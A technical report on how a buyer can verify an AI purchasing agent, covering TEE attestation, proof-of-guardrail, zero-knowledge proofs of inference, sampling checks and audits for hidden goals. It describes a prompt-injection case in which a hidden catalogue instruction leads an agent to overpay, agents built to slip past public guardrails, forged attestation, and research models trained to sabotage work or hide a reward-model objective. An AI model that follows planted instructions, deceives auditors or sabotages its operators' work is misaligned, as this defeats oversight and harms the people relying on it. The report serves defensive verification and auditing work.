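### Whom Birch has to trust

Birch relies on the chip maker to protect the signing keys and certify only genuine hardware. It also relies on the publisher of the reference values to approve only sound software, because an approved container with a back door would pass every later check.

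A TEE ought to remove the cloud company from this list, but sometimes the cloud company is also the hardware vendor. Amazon designs Nitro Enclaves and runs the servers, so anyone who accepts a Nitro report trusts Amazon in both roles. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same work on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can choose which report to believe. This makes results harder to fake but puts secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose them.

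### Proof-of-Guardrail

Alder may be willing to publish its guardrail but not its system prompt or negotiating strategy. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system for this situation in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). It is designed for cases where a developer advertises a safety check but skips it, misconfigures it or runs a weakened version.

The developer puts the public guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, which controls everything that enters and leaves the agent, including its tool calls. A TEE loads and measures the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent as a secret input, which the TEE does not measure. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a signed report containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the request and response together.

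A user can check the report offline, and no outside auditor has to see the agent. The user builds the wrapper from its source code, compares its hash with the one in the report, checks that the request and response match, and traces the signature to the TEE's vendor.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They tested two guardrails, one using Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the other using Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web. They then simulated tampering, and verification detected all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 to alter the signed report and all 100 to alter the response.

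| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's response to the same prompts | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's response to factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing a report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, but that fits only the first two rows; the average of all four is 30%. Individual times also varied widely, so these percentages are rough. These delays hardly matter for a purchasing agent that negotiates over hours or days.

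The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. Running it continuously for a month would cost about $140, which is small compared with an order worth €169,000.

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should present the proof as a proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Loki caught 81% of false claims.

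A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. The paper's example is a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a valid proof. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, perhaps by running commands inside the enclave that bypass the guardrail. The paper's remedy is to let developers load only text, such as prompts, not executable code. It also advises users to ask for proofs only of guardrails that the wider research community has tested and recommends.

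Another gap in the prototype is that its enclave could not measure GPT-5.1 or Llama Guard 3, because both ran on outside companies' servers. The proof shows that the wrapper sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard 3 and applied the answer, but not which model produced that answer. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such services.

Alder's purchasing rules suit this design better than a safety classifier does. A program that checks whether a price is below €900 gives the same answer every time, needs no outside model, and is hard to manipulate. However, the published guardrail includes its settings, so Birch could read Alder's maximum price in them. Alder could load the limits secretly with the agent, but then the proof would show only that some limits applied, so an auditor would have to approve a hash of the real ones.

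### Running a safety test inside a TEE

Test results for a model's exact weights are useful to Birch only if it can believe them, and independent tests are hard to arrange. Model providers rarely hand their weights to auditors, and auditors don't want to reveal their test questions, because a provider could train its model to answer them. Schnabl and colleagues' attested audit keeps each side's material secret from the other:

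1. The provider and auditor each check that the TEE is running the agreed public software. They then encrypt their material, the weights on one side and the test on the other, so that only the TEE can read it.
2. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to a single overall score. It publishes this statement in a public log.
3. Later, a TEE serving the model to users compares the hash of the loaded weights with the one in the log and refuses to continue if they differ.
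4. Each answer to a user comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and the score.

This also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic requests. To fit the model into a Nitro enclave, they compressed it by storing its weights at lower precision. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A GPU running the uncompressed model without a TEE produced 202 tokens a second, at $0.12 per 100,000.

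The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, but the protection itself explains only part of the difference. An ordinary processor without the enclave cost $2.61, 22 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Chan and colleagues cite a much lower overhead, about 15%, for the H100's protected mode, although their own results come from simulations.

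The protocol also lets a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though some of the gap may be due to differences in how much text each could process at once.

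For Birch, the main drawback is that the audit tests a model on its own. A good score on toxic requests is little help in predicting how the model will handle a discount offer with Alder's prompt and tools. Alder could commission a test of the whole agent, but would have to repeat the test after each change to the prompt. Jin and colleagues consider their own method more flexible because a developer can change the agent and keep the same guardrail.

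### False reports and hosted models

A correctly formatted token doesn't prove that secure hardware produced it. RFC 9711 sets no minimum level of security, and some implementations protect their signing key only with ordinary software. On such a machine, Alder could hash the approved files, sign the hashes, and run something else.

It might do so to save money. Chan and colleagues describe a host that charges for a model with 70 billion parameters but serves one with 8 billion, whose answers are good enough that the switch goes unnoticed. Birch's verifier must therefore check both that the signature is valid and that the signing key belongs to a TEE.

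Alder itself faces a similar problem if it reaches its model through a provider's online service. Its server can prove which prompt it sent and which service it contacted, but the model runs elsewhere. The provider could replace the weights and keep the name, and every hash Alder can compute would stay the same. The model's published description, called a model card, doesn't help because nothing cryptographic ties it to the deployed model, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

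Messous and colleagues suggest that the token for a hosted model include the model's name, which the verifier can match to an endorsement from the provider. Birch must then trust the provider about which model is running. The provider could give stronger evidence by running the model in its own TEE and supplying a report, as in the attested audit, or by producing a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no special hardware but takes far more computation.

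### What happens after the measurement

A report made at the start cannot cover what the agent reads later, such as the catalogue page with the hidden instruction. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) therefore proposes a separate check on each action before it takes effect.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every user session starts in a new enclave with empty memory. This doesn't solve the problem for an agent that negotiates for three weeks. The agent needs its earlier notes, so Alder would have to load them again each session, including any false ones.

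Alder can still record what the agent read. Tsyrulnikov's receipt includes a hash of the exact request the model received and a hash of its response. If Alder keeps the original text, it can later prove that the hidden line reached the model just before the order. This would help Alder investigate the order but wouldn't prevent it.

### Updates that break the match

Because any edit changes the hash, Birch's verifier will reject an updated agent until somebody approves the new version. The delay is most awkward for a security patch. If approval takes three days, Alder must either run software with a known flaw for those three days or stop buying.

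Separate hashes make the list of approved values easier to maintain. Suppose Alder has approved two models, three prompts and four versions of its tools. A single hash of all three would need 24 approved values to cover every combination, while separate hashes need only nine. But the shorter list permits all 24 combinations, and Alder may have tested only a few. For example, a new model might ignore a warning in an old prompt that the previous model always followed.

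The verifier also has to remove old values from its list. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in last year's container, the container's hash will still match until the verifier removes it, and a dishonest operator could run the old version to exploit the flaw.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, several research teams showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat the TEEs of both leading processor makers. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on Intel's SGX, and Intel (2025) acknowledged that they could expose the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in a TEE, and the signature will pass the verifier's check.

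A third attack, TEE.fail, affected newer Intel and AMD products. According to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, it also undermined reports from Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's protection relies on the processor's TEE. A report from the GPU is therefore not an independent check on the processor.

Both manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel said it did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, although it pointed to a setting on its newer processors that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail, and it said the same about another attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But AMD did release updates in December 2025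 for at least one flaw that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears intruders on the network. It makes less sense for Birch, because if Alder keeps the server in its own office, the people with physical access work for the company that Birch is trying to check.

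Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says that a platform's owner can identify its machines through their certificates. Birch could therefore accept reports only from an established cloud company's servers, which Alder's staff cannot physically reach.

This protects Birch from Alder but not from the cloud company. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's TEE that can be exploited without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change protected memory and to forge attestation reports.

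Birch can allow for such flaws by limiting how much depends on any one report. RFC 9711 gives the example of a relying party that partly trusts a system and permits payments only up to a certain amount. Birch might ship ten laptops based on a valid report alone, but call Alder's procurement office before it starts configuring 200.

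## Proving that a stated model produced an output

If Alder keeps its server in its own office, Birch may not trust any report from the server's hardware. Alder can instead offer a mathematical proof that the stated model produced the output, and Birch can check the proof on its own computer. Birch then has to trust the cryptography, but not Alder's chips, Alder's staff or a cloud company.

The proof shows only that the output y is what the model F computes from the weights W, the prompt x and the random numbers r used to choose between likely words. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes this as y = F(W, x, r). Someone other than Alder, the prover, must supply the random numbers, because otherwise Alder could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked.

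When an outside provider runs Alder's model, the provider produces the proof, so Alder has as much reason as Birch to check it. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the claim is true, so the provider can keep its weights secret. Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that such a proof can also hide the prompt from whoever checks it, but not from the provider, which has to read the prompt to run the model.

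### Commit, translate, prove, verify

1. The provider commits to the weights in advance. It might hash them in small blocks, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains, which it publishes. This structure is a Merkle tree. The provider can later reveal any block along with the few hashes that connect it to the published one, but it can't pass off a different block as the original.
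2. The provider translates the model's computation into equations between whole numbers. A matrix multiplication becomes a set of sums of products.
3. For each request, the provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and constructs a proof that they satisfy every equation.
4. Birch checks the proof against the published commitment, the prompt and the answer, without rerunning the model.

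Most of the equations set a long sum equal to a certain total. The sumcheck protocol lets Birch test such an equation without doing the addition. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they add up to 17. Both sides treat them as the values of h(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1.

- The provider adds h(x, 0) and h(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. Birch tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17. It then picks a random x, say 4, which turns the claim into 8 + 4 = 12.
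- The provider sends h(4, y), which is 14y − 1. Birch tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets −1 and 13, and confirms the total of 12. It picks a random y, say 3, which gives 41.
- The provider opens its commitment to show that h(4, 3) really is 41.

A provider that claimed a total of 18 would have to start with a different line from 8 + x. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless Birch happens to pick the point where they cross, the provider must defend another false claim in the next round. The last false claim then fails when checked against the commitment. Real systems draw the random numbers from very large sets, with about 2<sup>124</sup> members in Sable's case, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass by chance.

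Adding four numbers doesn't require a protocol, but the protocol can check a sum of a million terms in about 20 rounds because each round halves the number of terms. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how provers chain these checks through a whole model. Each check reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about the layer before it, until the only remaining claims are about the prompt and the committed weights.

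### The model has to use whole numbers

Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. Because of this rounding, the result depends on the order of the additions, so the same model can produce different outputs for the same prompt on different machines. A proof needs a single correct output, so Sable replaces the model with an integer version, which the provider must serve to its customers.

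The replacement reduces accuracy somewhat. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version and the original ranked the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. If Alder tested its agent on the original model, it needs to repeat the tests on the integer version.

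Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove the outputs of a provider's ordinary floating-point service without changing the service. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### Why attention and other non-linear steps are expensive

Addition and multiplication translate directly into equations, but exponentials and square roots don't. For those, the prover uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that each pair it used is in the table. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries. Division needs no table, because the prover can show that a = b ÷ c by showing that a × c = b.

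Each lookup takes little compute, but attention requires a huge number of them. Attention is the part of the model that compares each token with every earlier one and scores each pair. The softmax function then turns the scores into proportions by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their total. Qwen2.5-32B does this 40 times in each of its 64 layers, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces about 21 billion scores, and one of 16,384 tokens produces about 344 billion.

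Sable needs a lookup for each score and must also commit to the resulting proportion. Attention therefore accounts for about a fifth of all lookups at 4,096 tokens and almost half at 16,384. In Solberg's profile of the prover, the softmax part of one layer took 0.119 seconds for the shorter text and 1.25 seconds for the longer one, so quadrupling the length made it take over ten times as long.

Very short texts don't show this growth, because the work on the weights is about the same at any length. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs for the small GPT-2 models take only about 1.8 times as long.

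*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives more general reasons why proving takes so much computation and memory. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, which ordinary inference can discard, so it needs far more memory. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT, an earlier prover, on GPT-2 and found that its peak memory use rose from 240.5 GB at 64 tokens to 532.4 GB at 256 tokens. They made proving GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the computation into parts and proving them in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment, so the prover can't change the values that pass between them.

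### What a proof costs

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues ran zkLLM, a prover from 2024, on Llama-2-7B (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*). It took 388 seconds to construct a proof and 2.36 seconds to verify it. For another prover, zkPyTorch, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds a token on Llama-3 8B. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 83 hours.

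The newest systems are much faster:

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Time to prove | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | One processor core | 1 | 150 s | 150 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 192-core server | 64 | 147.7 s | 2.3 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | A100 GPU | 2,048 | 803 s | 0.39 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.023 s |
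| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 0.024 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 GPU | Up to about 16,000 | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | H100 GPU | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | 0.009 s |

At Sable's rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 45 seconds instead of 83 hours. Part of the gain comes from using a GPU instead of one processor core, and part comes from proving a whole reply at once. Xia and colleagues explain that this avoids proving the growing text again for every new token.

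The proofs in the table cover different things. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. That wouldn't cover the model number, quantity and price in an order for laptops. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. According to Solberg, who has a competing system, FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

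Sable checks every generated token, the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

If Alder runs such a model with 4,096 tokens of context, proving the step that produced its order would take a minute and a half and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Birch would download about 135 MiB and spend 19 seconds checking the proof on one processor core. Proving all 500 steps of a long negotiation would cost about $32 and occupy the GPU for nearly 13 hours.

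Context length is a bigger obstacle than price. An agent that has read dozens of catalogue pages and emails may have far more than 16,384 tokens in its context. When Solberg tried a text twice that long, the prover ran out of memory on a 96 GB GPU.

Proofs can also replace the hardware in an audit of the model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model's owner commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the owner can't train the model on them. The owner then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token test, proving the main operations took 131 seconds.

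### Checking a random part of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of this expense by checking only a small part of each computation:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model, then commits to all the intermediate values and sends the answer.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects a path through the network from one output value back to the input.
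4. The provider reveals the values and weights along that path, along with every value that feeds into it.
5. The verifier recalculates each value on the path and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

The provider must commit before it learns the path, or it could correct only the values the verifier will check. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, and about 3.4 MB of data had to be sent.

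Each run of the protocol reveals some of the model's weights, and the chance of catching a cheat depends on how the provider cheats. The check works well if the provider runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's values. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it came from and found measurable differences on every path they tested.

A provider that invents the intermediate values is harder to catch. It could alter just one of the N values in the widest layer, and a random path would have at most a 1 in N chance of including it. In a layer 4,096 values wide, like those in Llama-2-7B, that chance is 0.024%. A 50% chance of detection would take about 2,800 paths, which is nearly 10 GB of data at 3.4 MB per path.

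Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the values, and all failed. In the largest experiment, the forged values differed clearly from the correct ones on all 3.5 million paths. But these results cover only the attacks they tried, and security against arbitrary cheating on language models remains an open problem.

They recommend the protocol for cases where a provider answers many requests and faces penalties if caught cheating. That fits Alder, which checks its model provider over thousands of requests, but not Birch, which may receive one large order from Alder this year and has only one chance to catch a cheat.

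The same problem arises if the verifier checks whole requests at random. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposes committing to records of all the work and then rerunning a random sample, or proving it once proofs are mature enough. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, checking 60 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one that used the cheaper model. But if the provider cheated on only one request in 1,000, the chance would be 6%.

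Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol with two competing servers. If the servers' answers differ, the verifier narrows the disagreement to a single step, which it can check itself. This takes about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps. At least one server must be honest, and both need the model's weights, which rules out most closed models.

### Checking hidden states and outputs

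A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. They differ between models, so they can be used to identify which model ran. SVIP, a 2024 protocol, uses a small extra model trained to predict a label from the last layer's hidden states. The verifier compares this prediction with the expected label, which is calculated from the prompt. A secret that changes regularly makes it harder for the provider to work out how to fake a match.

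*TopLoc* (2025) points out that SVIP relies on a trusted third party to retrain the extra model. SVIP also requires that the provider never learn a customer's secret, but the provider could get one by signing up as a customer. The evidence SVIP produces is statistical.

In TopLoc's own method, the provider stores a compressed fingerprint of the hidden states, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 16 kB for 2,000 tokens. A verifier recomputes the hidden states with its own copy of the model and checks them against the fingerprint. In TopLoc's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. However, the verifier needs the weights and the prompt, and Alder's prompt is confidential.

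The simplest check uses only the outputs. Alder could send the same prompts to its provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. If the real model accepts a first offer in 60% of runs and a cheaper model in 50%, Alder would need about 210 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting the substitution, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need far fewer if it knew the random seed because, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain, it could then compare each token with the one the real model would have produced.

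Without the seed, the comparison shows how the provider usually behaves but not which model wrote a particular order. A provider that recognises the test prompts can use the stated model for those and a cheaper one for everything else.

### A correct computation of a bad order

Even a perfect proof of inference does not show whether the output served the operator. The catalogue page with the hidden instruction became part of the model's prompt, so a proof of the model's answer would be valid even though Alder overpaid.

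*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates three doubts about an automated decision: the program might not reflect what the person wanted, it might have received the wrong inputs, or the output might not be what the program computed from those inputs. A proof of inference settles only the third doubt.

The proof also doesn't cover what happens to the model's output afterwards. The code around the model turns that output into an order, and it could change the quantity from 20 to 200. Birch must therefore confirm that the order it received matches the output in the proof.

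### Comparing proofs, sampling and TEEs

A TEE report is the practical choice for most of the negotiation, because it adds little delay and works with long contexts. A proof makes more sense for the final order, when €169,000 is at stake and Birch doesn't trust the server. The sampling methods suit Alder's checks on its own model provider.

| Method | What the verifier must assume | Cost | Guarantee |
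|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography is sound, and the published commitment is to the right model | 41 to 50 times the original computation in Sable, which doesn't yet hide the weights | The stated model produced this output from this prompt; a false proof has a negligible chance of passing |
| Random paths | The provider runs a real model and doesn't invent intermediate values | Milliseconds and 3.4 MB; reveals some weights | Detected a different model in every test; at most a 1 in N chance per path against invented values |
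| Two competing servers | At least one is honest | Running the model twice | Identifies the wrong answer when the two disagree |
| SVIP | A third party trains the extra model honestly, and the secret stays secret | Training for each model, repeated regularly | Statistical evidence of which model ran |
| TopLoc | The verifier has the weights and the prompt | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus recomputing the hidden states | Statistical, with no errors in its tests |
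| Comparing outputs | The verifier has a trusted copy, and the provider can't recognise the tests | Often hundreds of requests | Evidence of the provider's usual behaviour, not of any one output |
| TEE | The chip maker is honest, and nobody has broken the hardware | 25% to 38% more time in the tests by Jin and colleagues | The approved code was loaded; an attacker with a stolen signing key can fake the report |

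## Finding out what goals a model has learned

Birch can use a TEE report or a proof of inference to verify which weights produced Alder's order, but not to find out what those weights incline the model to do. A large model has billions of weights, and none of them stores a goal that an auditor could look up. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and many different tendencies can lead to the same score.

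Suppose the model picked the cheapest laptop in every training exercise. It may have learned to compare prices, but if the catalogues always listed the cheapest laptop first, it may have learned to pick the first item instead. Both goals would lead to the same choices until the model was given a catalogue in a different order, such as one sorted by brand.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) also uses "goal" to describe behaviour. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict what it does.

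Before deployment, an operator or outside auditor can gather three kinds of evidence. How much of it Alder can get depends on its provider.

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | If the provider hosts Alder's model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour across many scenarios | Permission to send prompts | Alder can collect it |
| Training data | The provider's datasets | Only the provider, or an auditor it admits, can search them |
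| Internal activity | The weights | Only the provider, or an auditor it admits, can read it |

### Behaviour across many scenarios

Alder can test its agent on simulated purchases, changing one detail at a time. It might offer the same two laptops at the same prices, then swap their order on the page, their brand names or the tone of the sales pitch. If the agent's choice changes with the order, Alder has found a tendency that nobody wrote down.

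If Alder simulates 3,000 purchases and finds no bad choices, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad choices is below 0.1%, but only for purchases like the ones it simulated. Behavioural evidence is also weaker if a model can recognise a test or reason where nobody can read it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

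In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to study the results.

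The human auditor identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%. The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage by the other two, but the averages hid this evidence. The human auditor found it by reading the worst-scoring conversations. Alder should do the same, because an agent that buys well in 990 runs and disastrously in ten still has an excellent average.

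Five models are too few to establish error rates. At 95% confidence, catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

### A model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied concealment by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it makes mistakes that the language model can learn to exploit.

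Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the objective got into the model:

1. The model trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
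2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

Marks and colleagues trained a model on 47 preferences and held back five others as a check. The model acted on those five too, so it had learned something more general than the 47 preferences in its training.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams combined searches of the training data, analysis of the model's internal activity and behavioural attacks. One attack, introduced by Marks and colleagues, has the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model has learned to hide its objective when it answers as the assistant, but may reveal it when it writes as the user.

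Alder has the same access to a hosted model as the fourth team had. The result is only a weak warning, because the teams may also have differed in skill and each could play only once.

AI agents can play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 project at Anthropic, found that a single agent uncovered the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the developers had used the same game while improving them.

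### Searching the training data

The planted objective was unusually easy to trace because the training data contained documents about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some auditing agents a tool for searching the text from the first training stage. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later stages did worse, because they expected to find the problem there and spent most of their effort on that data.

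Training data can also explain faults that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Readings of its internal activity suggested that the model treated the user as a non-native speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

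A search works only if the auditor has some idea what to look for. If the model learned to pick the top line because of how the training catalogues were sorted, no document in the data recommends doing so, so an auditor would first have to notice the habit in the model's behaviour and then check the order of the catalogues. Alder could ask its provider to run such a search, but would have to trust the reported result.

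### Turning internal activity into text

A model's activations, also called hidden states, are the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. A sparse autoencoder, one of the older tools for reading them, breaks each list into a combination of features, such as "chocolate in a recipe", which somebody then has to interpret. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training it requires example activations for which researchers already know the right answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that if the examples are too few or too similar, the oracle may memorise superficial patterns.

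Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. It consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study:

1. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a short description of it.
2. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖².

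The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. A description can score well by helping the reconstructor even if some of it is false, so the score doesn't directly measure truth.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the hidden-objective game. In a typical success, the auditing agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations behind the reply, and found references to known biases in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without an NLA won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress for auditors who can't see the training data, although they would still miss the objective in at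 least 85% of attempts.

The descriptions are often wrong in detail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checked a released NLA and could trace only about 2% of its specific claims to the activation. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, the same kind of check recovered it only 28% of the time. General themes held up better than specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise trust themes more, especially those that recur at several points in a text.

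Another objection is that a verbalizer may simply guess the text that the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. If Alder's agent had just read the catalogue page with the hidden instruction, a description such as "should favour this supplier" might only repeat the page, whether or not the agent meant to obey the instruction.

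*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar limit. In its framework, reading activations can beat reading the transcript only for information that the model learned in training and that never appears in the conversation. Learned tendencies are information of this kind, so these tools are better suited to auditing a model than to detecting a prompt injection.

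If Alder fine-tunes an open model on its purchasing records, an auditor can compare the model's activations before and after. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) made this comparison on models that had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored well above a method that used only the models' outputs. However, a simpler comparison method that required no training did better on average than both NLAs and activation oracles.

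### Comparing the tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
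|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

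The three best tools don't need the weights, so Alder could use them on a hosted model if the provider's interface allowed it. One model with a hidden behaviour gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. None of the tools that read or altered activations helped. Birch or Alder might worry about a similar behaviour, such as a purchasing model being lenient with one vendor, and the same method might reveal it.

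Investigators' success depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. They did best on models that had learned it from documents describing it, succeeding in 51.3% of runs on average across the tools. They did worst on models that had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. For those models the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups better resembles a model that developed a bad tendency by accident.

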